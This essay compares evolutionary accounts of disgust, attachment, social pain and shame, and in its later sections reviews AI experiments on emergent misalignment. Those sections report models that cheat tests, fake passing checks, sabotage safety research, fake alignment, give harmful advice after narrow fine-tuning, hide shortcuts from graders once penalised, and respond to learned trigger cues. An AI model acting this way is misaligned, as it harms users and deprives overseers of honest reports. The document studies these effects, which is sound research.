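In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether prairie voles need the receptor to form pair bonds. They used gene editing to create three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the receptor. Each vole lived with a normal mate for a week. The researchers then tethered the mate and an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex in separate parts of an enclosure and let the test animal move freely for three hours. A bonded vole spends much of that time huddled against its mate.

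Males and females in all three mutant lines preferred their mates, much as normal voles did. Two lines had at least 21 mutants of each sex in this test, and the third had eight. Mutant parents also spent as much time with their pups as normal parents. But mutant mothers nursed less well, and their pups weighed less at weaning. In mice, mothers without the receptor can't release milk, and all their pups die within a day.

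Drugs in the earlier experiments may also have affected other receptors. Or voles that never had the receptor may develop another way to bond, perhaps with oxytocin acting through the receptor for vasopressin, a related hormone. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in either hormone, but they could not rule out subtler changes. Later work suggests that the receptor affects how quickly voles bond. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships* reports that mutants were less likely than normal voles to bond with a littermate after less than a week together, although they formed pair bonds when given longer.

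These results weaken the claim about oxytocin more than the claim about the circuit. Both kinds of attachment survived the loss of the receptor, which could happen if they share one system with a backup or if they use two separate systems, each with its own backup. Shared oxytocin was never decisive evidence that pair bonding developed from maternal care. Berendzen and colleagues point out that monogamy has repeatedly involved oxytocin, vasopressin and related molecules in very different animals, including a songbird and some fish, which don't nurse their young. Maternal care and pair bonding in mammals could therefore both have developed from something older.

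A better test would be to damage the ventral pallidum or the medial preoptic area in new mothers and in newly mated voles. If the same damage prevented both kinds of attachment, the two would depend on a shared brain region as well as a shared hormone.

The human evidence is weaker. *The Neurobiological Basis of Love*, a meta-analysis of brain scans, found that maternal and passionate love both activated a dopamine-producing area of the midbrain, and interpreted this as a sign of a common evolutionary origin. But that area also responds to food and money, so shared activation alone does not show a common origin. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love*, which treats the co-option theory as plausible, notes that some of the circuits found in voles do not appear to be involved in human romantic love.

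### Left out of a ball game

In 2003 the psychologists Naomi Eisenberger, Matthew Lieberman and Kipling Williams scanned the brains of 13 people as they played a computer game called Cyberball. Participants believed they were tossing a ball with two other people, but a program controlled both. After a while, the other players stopped throwing them the ball.

Participants found this upsetting, and activity increased in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in how unpleasant people find physical pain. Those who reported more distress showed more activity there. The correlation was 0.88, though 13 people are too few to estimate it well.

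The researchers explained the overlap by co-option. Pain originally warned animals of injury. Young mammals depend on their carers for a long time, so separation can be as dangerous as a wound. According to *The optimal calibration hypothesis*, adding social threats to an existing alarm would have been more efficient than having two separate ones. On this account, genetic evolution linked social threats to the unpleasantness of pain, but not to the sensation of being cut or burned.

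Experiments on other primates give some support for this. *Acetaminophen Reduces Social Pain* (DeWall, MacDonald and colleagues, 2010) cites studies in which damage to the anterior cingulate reduced the distress calls of animals separated from their carers or group, and electrically stimulating the area produced such calls. These studies are better evidence than a scan because they show that the region contributes to the response, but they don't show that the response came from pain.

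Later scans have mostly weakened the original finding. *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity* describes a meta-analysis of rejection studies that confirmed activity in the anterior insula but found activity in a lower part of the cingulate instead of the dorsal part. Labek and Viviani (2024), in *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion*, also found activity in this lower part, but the same areas were active, though less so, when participants watched the game without being excluded. Some of what looked like social pain may therefore have been a response to watching other people play.

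Cyberball is also an odd test of a theory about infants who lose their mothers, since in the game strangers stop throwing the player a ball. Exclusion and separation may cause different kinds of distress. *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts* found that the brain networks that contributed more to people's empathy differed depending on whether the other person was suffering exclusion or separation.

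The most direct challenge came from Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues in 2014. They scanned 60 people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up. In some trials participants felt painful heat or harmless warmth, and in others they looked at a photograph of their former partner or a friend. The researchers trained one program to recognise the pattern of brain activity for pain and another to recognise the one for rejection. In people whose scans had not been used in training, the first program distinguished pain from warmth with 92 per cent accuracy, and the second distinguished the former partner from the friend with 80 per cent accuracy. But each performed at chance on the other's task. Even within the dorsal cingulate, the two patterns were unrelated.

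### Painkillers for hurt feelings

If rejection uses the pain system, a painkiller should make it hurt less. In the first of two experiments by DeWall and colleagues, 62 students took either acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo daily for three weeks and reported each evening how hurt they had felt that day. Hurt feelings declined slightly in the acetaminophen group and did not change significantly in the placebo group.

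By the last day, the acetaminophen group scored 0.38 points lower, but 0.14 points of that gap already existed on the first evening. The difference between the two groups' rates of change was only marginally significant (*p* ≈ 0.10).

In the second experiment, 25 students took a double dose of acetaminophen or a placebo for three weeks and then played Cyberball in a scanner. Acetaminophen reduced activity in the dorsal cingulate and anterior insula. But the ten people who took it reported as much distress at being excluded as the 15 who took the placebo, which doesn't fit the idea that the drug dulls the pain of rejection.

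In *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses to social rejection*, Hofman, Wieser and van der Veen (2021) gave 72 students acetaminophen or a placebo before a task in which other people appeared to accept or reject them. Unexpected rejection slowed the students' hearts, and the drug did not change this or the brain responses the researchers measured. But students on the placebo gradually predicted fewer acceptances, while those on acetaminophen stayed optimistic. Hofman and colleagues suggest that rejection hurt the acetaminophen group less, so they learned less from it. The drug might also have made them pay less attention.

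*Social pain*, a review of treatments, concludes that all the acetaminophen studies it covered found reduced social pain. This overstates the evidence, because one of those studies found this same pattern of predictions, and the students' predictions are only indirect evidence of how they felt.

Acetaminophen also affects more than pain. In experiments by Geoffrey Durso and colleagues, people who had taken it rated unpleasant photographs as less unpleasant and pleasant ones as less pleasant. A drug that dulls emotional reactions in general would dull the reaction to rejection too, even if rejection had nothing to do with pain.

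### Why brain overlap is weak evidence of ancestry

A brain region that responds to both pain and rejection may contain separate cells for each, and Anderson's survey of neural reuse suggests that it responds to many other things too. Suppose, then, that a region involved in pain has an 80 per cent chance of responding to rejection even if the two have no special connection, and a 95 per cent chance if one came from the other. Someone who starts out thinking co-option is as likely as not, and then sees the overlap, should raise that estimate only slightly:

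0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent

The figures are rough, but the estimate will barely move whenever overlap is common anyway.

The overlap between rejection and pain also doesn't show whether either developed from the other. It would look the same if rejection had developed from pain, if pain had developed from rejection, or if both had developed from a general alarm response. It could even come from learning, since small children are often hurt and alone at the same time.

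A lack of overlap doesn't rule out common ancestry either. Two of the three small bones in the human middle ear evolved from bones in the jaw joint of our distant ancestors. Biologists discovered this by comparing living species, embryos and fossils, and could not have learned it from how the bones work in hearing today. Woo and colleagues concluded from the separate patterns they found that rejection does not co-opt pain circuitry. That is reasonable as a claim about how adult brains work now, but the two systems could have started as one and since diverged.

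Comparisons between species are more informative because they can show which trait is older. Comparing close relatives that differ in the newer trait, such as prairie and meadow voles, can also show what else changed with it, and researchers can then alter that feature and observe the effect. This evidence isn't conclusive, as the voles without oxytocin receptors show, but in that case an experiment could prove a plausible explanation wrong.

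### Shame and submission

Daniel Fessler, the anthropologist who surveyed disgust and meat-eating, traces shame to the behaviour of low-ranking animals. A subordinate primate that crouches and looks away from a dominant one is less likely to be attacked. Ashamed people also slump, lower their heads and avoid others' eyes. Fessler argues that the feeling behind this posture was originally about being outranked. In his account, natural selection extended it to failures to meet the group's standards when human ancestors came to depend on cooperation, because people who broke the rules risked losing those they cooperated with.

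Fessler's fieldwork in Bengkulu, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, may have found a trace of shame's older use. People there said they felt *malu*, the local word for shame, in the presence of someone important, even when they had done nothing wrong. Californians did not describe shame this way. If Fessler is right, shame kept its posture and its painful sense of being small when it acquired its new use, and in Bengkulu the old trigger still works too. But *malu* may instead cover two feelings that English speakers keep apart, just as "disgust" may cover several.

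More recent work focuses on what shame does now. *The evolution of shame and its display* describes it as a forecast of how much others would devalue a person for an act, weighted by the chance that they would find out. For example, if a theft would lower others' esteem for someone by 8 points on some scale and the chance of discovery is one in four, contemplating it should produce 2 points of shame. A person who feels too little shame will lose other people's goodwill, while one who feels too much will work harder to avoid disapproval than is worthwhile.

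In 2018 the psychologist Daniel Sznycer and his colleagues tested the main part of this idea with 899 people in 15 small-scale societies around the world. Some participants rated how ashamed they would feel if they did various things, such as stealing. Others in the same community rated how badly they would think of someone who did them. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.84.

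A high correlation is easier to find when the acts range from trivial to terrible, since almost anyone can tell those apart. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* therefore used separate sets of appropriate, mildly disgraceful and disgraceful acts. Within each set, shame still closely followed the judgments of local audiences in the United States and India. It also tended to follow the judgments of audiences in the other country, though this may be because both populations know settings such as libraries and metros.

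The forecasting account therefore has good support, but it doesn't depend on Fessler's history. Natural selection could have built such a forecast from a submission system or from something else, and people could also learn what their neighbours disapprove of and feel bad accordingly. Even the posture has another possible explanation. *The evolution of shame and its display* also considers the possibility that a person who looks down and says little gives an audience less to notice and remember.

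### Where disgust ranks

The table compares the evidence for the three cases with the evidence for disgust at wrongdoing.

| Case | Evidence that the older use came first | Effect of interfering with the older system |
|---|---|---|
| Pair bonds | Strong: all mammals have maternal bonds, but few have pair bonds | Drugs and local changes to receptors affect bonding, but voles born without the oxytocin receptor still bond |
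| Rejection | Strong: animals without social bonds also react to injury | Brain damage reduces separation calls in other primates; painkiller results in people are mixed |
| Disgust at wrongdoing | Strong: newborns and rats reject bitter liquids | Ginger softens judgments of some purity offences, which often involve something physically disgusting |
| Shame | Fairly strong: other primates have submission displays | No comparable evidence |

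The case that disgust was repurposed is weaker than the case for pair bonds, roughly as strong as the one for rejection, and stronger than the one for shame. Disgust's original function is as well established as any of the others. The weak part is its link to wrongdoing, just as the weak part for rejection is its link to physical pain. Rejection has better evidence from animals, but disgust has better evidence from brain scans. Gan and colleagues' disgust pattern also responded to unfair offers, whereas Woo's pain pattern did not respond to rejection. Since pain and rejection are both unpleasant, Woo's result suggests that two bad experiences don't automatically produce matching patterns, which makes Gan's result a little more impressive. But the two teams used different methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

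Disgust may have acquired its new use through learning, whereas the main accounts of the other three cases all rely on genetic evolution, even if culture decides which acts are shameful. Prairie voles prefer their mates without being taught to, but adults teach children what is disgusting, and vegetarians can acquire a new disgust within a few years. Comparing species can show that the rejection of bad food is older than disgust at thieves. It is much less helpful for deciding whether genes or learning connected the two, because no close relative of humans has similar rules about theft but lacks the disgust.

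## Training signals in AI models that spread beyond their target

Researchers can train copies of one AI model on lessons that differ in a single respect and then look for other changes. In several such experiments, models that learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing unsafe computer code, also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers can't run a similar experiment on children, because they would have to raise the same child twice, once among adults who grimace at thieves and once among adults who don't.

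This looks a little like disgust that starts as a response to rotting meat and extends to embezzlers. AI models can show how far a response can spread through learning alone and what affects the spread, but they can't show where human disgust came from because they have no genes or stomachs.

### Drives and training signals

Developers adjust an AI model with a training signal, which may be a reward, a penalty or a target output. Steven Byrnes thinks innate drives do the same job in the brain. In *Two subsystems*, he points out that the same learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on what it is rewarded for. He thinks squirrels and humans likewise have similar learning systems, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a human's might reward gaining status. He counts the drives underlying disgust as innate, and his idea of learned predictors may explain how meat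 comes to disgust vegetarians. He gives vomiting as an example of a behaviour that genes specify directly, down to the muscles.

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected training signals, and that the signals evolution produced are far more varied than theirs. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the brain's learning centre. His main human example is laughter. He describes an innate circuit that makes babies laugh at mild danger when they are basically safe, as in tickling. A predictor in the brain then learns to recognise more abstract versions of that situation, until adults laugh at jokes.

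In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) describe a related research proposal to infer the brain's reward functions and use them to specify what an AI system should do. They want to copy the brain selectively, because human brains also produce bias and warfare.

These works compare drives with training signals in general, and Byrnes separately applies his predictors to disgust. Comparing moral disgust with bad behaviour that spreads through an AI model extrapolates from their ideas. Marblestone says that developers don't train today's language models the way Byrnes thinks the brain works. He adds that if such models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory may have little relevance to AI safety. Experiments would therefore have to show whether the spread of bad behaviour in a model resembles disgust.

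### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. They used some 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of the examples involved any of these. Betley's team called this "emergent misalignment".

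The team also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests, so training on insecure code was not enough by itself to cause it. Betley's team suggested that the request mattered because a hidden flaw implies a malicious author, unlike code written for a class.

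Similarly, in humans, Rozin found that moral vegetarians were more disgusted by meat than health vegetarians were. But the vegetarians had chosen their own reasons, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Betley's team assigned the reasons, so its evidence that meaning matters is stronger, though it applies only to AI models.

### A villain in the network

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that the effect is not limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it misbehave broadly. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

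The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for wrong answers without giving it examples to copy. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than thousands of sample answers. Wang and colleagues inferred that the model probably already had an internal representation of bad behaviour that the reward could strengthen.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into components that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on wrong answers. They then raised the activity of each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour. In ordinary text, the strongest was most active during quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several others were associated with sarcasm.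 Raising the toxic persona's activity in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give harmful advice without warning, so training the model to give such advice strengthens the villain. This would also make the model more likely to do the other bad things villains do.

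Some invented numbers show why a good reason for the act could make such a difference. Suppose the chance that a model writes insecure code depends on a score:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

At first the score for writing insecure code is −4, a chance of about 2 per cent. Training can raise it by strengthening a narrow habit of writing insecure code or by strengthening the villain. If the two contribute equally, each step raises both by the same amount, in proportion to the remaining error (1 minus the chance). By the time the score reaches 4, a chance of 98 per cent, each has contributed 4 points. Suppose someone then asks an unrelated question that the original model would have answered harmfully 0.25 per cent of the time (a score of −6). The coding habit doesn't apply, but the villain still adds its 4 points, which raises the score to −2 and the chance of a harmful answer to 12 per cent.

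If the user asks for insecure code for a class, the score might start at 3, because a helpful assistant would probably comply. Training then has to add only 1 point to reach 4, and half of that point goes to the villain. This raises the chance of a harmful answer to the unrelated question from 0.25 to 0.4 per cent.

The woman in the earlier slaughterhouse example learned by the same kind of error correction. In both examples, when something already accounts for part of the outcome, less error remains to strengthen anything else. But the equal shares are only an assumption. If the coding habit strengthens much faster than the villain, the misbehaviour will barely spread.

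### Cheating with and without permission

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many reward models for passing automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in coding tasks from the company's real training. Jose and Stastny (2026) explain in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their training.

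MacDiarmid's team found that a sentence or so in the training instructions describing cheating as acceptable could largely prevent the other misconduct, although the models still cheated. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with the open model Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. In the runs without mitigation, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training, and their misconduct rose as they learned. Models that had permission to cheat scored about the same on misconduct as models that never learned to cheat.

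The researchers then tried to give the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, its answers favored cheating, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten measures, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

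Jose and Stastny suspect that Llama had already learned to associate cheating with bad character from its original training text, and that their documents were too few to undo this association and may have strengthened it. Creating a new association was easier. Another 19,000 documents described cheaters as people who judge acts by their consequences, and a model trained on them and then taught to cheat gave more answers that judged acts this way.

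Rozin's participants knew that the cockroach in their drink was sterile and still didn't want the drink. For both them and Llama, changing what was said or believed did not remove an older association. But people's reluctance to drink draws on an innate reaction, while everything Llama associated with cheating came from text.

### When cheating stays cheating

The Anthropic result has been hard to reproduce consistently. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. When the instructions described the available cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat. The increase in other misconduct varied and was minimal in the largest model.

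The institute also taught the models about the cheats through documents instead of instructions. The Olmo models then learned to cheat, but the GPT-OSS models did not. In one test, the model was a trading assistant whose programme would expand if another human manager were caught breaking the rules. The smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials after one training run and 39 per cent after another. Its average misconduct rates across all the misconduct tests were 12.8 and 10.0 per cent, so the misconduct was concentrated in a few situations.

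Permission to cheat didn't clearly help, either. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six different instructions about cheating, and the worst results on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. They ran each instruction only once, so chance could easily explain the differences. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that permission works in every model.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found almost no spread from cheating to other misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov let GPT-OSS 120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, discover cheats for themselves in varied programming tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and once replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some new tasks, including a chess game. But both models scored close to zero for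 misconduct on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except on one that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

| Study | Models | How the models learned about the cheats | Did other misconduct follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid's team | Anthropic's own | Documents or instructions | Yes, widely |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Instructions | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | Two Olmo, two GPT-OSS | Instructions, documents or both | In some models and tests |
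| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120b, Kimi K2.5 | Trial and error | Almost none |

Yudelson and Ivanov can't attribute their result to the models alone, because both models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on examples, as in Betley's experiment. They think their models may have learned separate tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat. They also suggest that documents about cheating may lead a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character.

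This second suggestion fits the table, but it does not easily explain "let's cheat." GPT-OSS evidently had the concept of cheating available while it cheated, yet the cheating did not spread to other behavior. The researchers also tried the opposite of permission and told the models that cheating was terrible and evil. If the meaning of the act always controlled the spread, this warning should have increased it, but it made almost no difference. However, they added the warning partway through training, when the models already cheated often. In terms of the worked example, most of the rise in score had already happened, so little was left for a villain to explain. A fairer test would give the warning from the first step.

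The cases where a response didn't spread are as relevant to disgust as the cases where it did, because they show that an existing association makes spreading possible but doesn't guarantee it. Likewise, people who compare embezzlers to maggots may never feel sick at the sight of an embezzler.

### Poisoned fish

A model that seems to behave well may still misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes that contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored on a road trip. But 4.3 per cent of its answers were harmful when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing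 trip.

The fishing trip example is the clearest evidence that the spread follows learned similarity, because the trip's only connection to poison is that it resembles the setting in which the model learned to recommend it. Disgust also seems to spread this way, as when people refuse good fudge shaped like faeces, or when a leather shoe reminds them of slaughter.

Dubiński and colleagues applied the same method to Betley's teaching requests, rephrasing the test questions to sound like requests for class materials. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching then misbehaved in 7.1 per cent of their answers, although they had looked normal on the standard questions. In GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3 per cent. Stating a legitimate purpose in training therefore doesn't always prevent the misbehaviour, and in some models it partly limits the misbehaviour to conversations that mention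 that purpose.

Inoculation prompts can become cues as well. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Afterwards, the models rarely claimed to be Hitler unless they were given that instruction, in which case they nearly always did. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction with the opposite meaning but mostly the same words.

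These experiments used fine-tuning on answers the model mostly hadn't written, whereas MacDiarmid's team used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues came closer to that method by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had generated, misbehaviour under the original instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent, and similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any. So permission may work better in the Anthropic setting than the Hitler result suggests, while still not preventing all misbehaviour.

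Retraining also has mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, though the model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave a similar model 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but it still gave harmful answers 0.41 per cent of the time when asked to format its replies like code, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. Learned disgust can also persist after expectations change, although nobody has shown that it does so for the same reason.

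### A penalty for saying it

In the experiments so far, the training signal encouraged bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a signal meant to discourage it. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

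Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by that much, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Those taken silently would have risen from 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty would have taught the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned without teaching it to stop taking them.

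Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty is the most likely reason it stopped mentioning them in the other run. Words such as "hack" predicted the penalty, so the model learned to avoid them.

Upbringing can also teach people to hide disgust without feeling it any less. A child scolded for grimacing at her grandmother's cooking may stop grimacing but still find the food revolting. This is one reason to be careful with studies that measure only facial expressions or words.

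### What the models lack

Researchers can look for the old disgust response in people's reactions to theft because nausea and gagging are recognisable whatever triggers them. A reward produces no such characteristic response. It is a number that changes the network and does not persist, and the resulting behaviour can take any form. The toxic persona is the nearest equivalent to the disgust response, because researchers can detect it and strengthen or weaken it. But it is not fixed in advance, since the network learned it from text, and different training sets activate different mixtures of it and the sarcastic components.

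The order of events also differs. People have the innate reaction before they learn the concept of theft, whereas GPT-4o had already learned from human writing that people who hide flaws in code tend to have bad intentions. The later training signal strengthened existing associations. An adult who becomes a vegetarian is closer to the model's case, since she knew about slaughter before it disgusted her. Unlike the model's misbehaviour, though, her new disgust still ends in a reaction she was born with.

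In Byrnes's account, a predictor adjusts only its own connections, so the woman who comes to feel sick at steak still understands meat as she did before. Training an AI model can change any part of the network, including the parts that represent cheating or honesty. Some methods train fewer weights. Jose and Stastny trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, yet the misconduct still spread. But the added weights affected how the model handled every subject, and no separate, unchanging system limited or corrected the result.

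In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) emphasises that language models have not undergone natural selection. He treats spitting out a bitter berry as a substitute for selection, because the bad taste stops the mistake before the poison can kill the animal. Selection also removes animals whose tastes regularly mislead them. Language models have no body to maintain and no offspring, so in his terms they have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. He concludes that there is no reason to expect them to want power.

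He is right that no drive for survival produced the misbehaviour in these experiments, but a model can apparently learn the behaviour without the drive. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were especially likely to mention wanting control, a common desire among characters in human writing.

Because the experiments involved no selection, they help show whether disgust could have spread to wrongdoers as a byproduct. Emergent misalignment was a byproduct, since no developer wanted it and it did not help the models survive. Yet it spread far beyond its original target and followed recognisable lines of similarity. Moral disgust could therefore be just as widespread and orderly even if selection never favoured its spread to wrongdoers. Experiments on language models cannot settle whether selection did favour that spread in humans.
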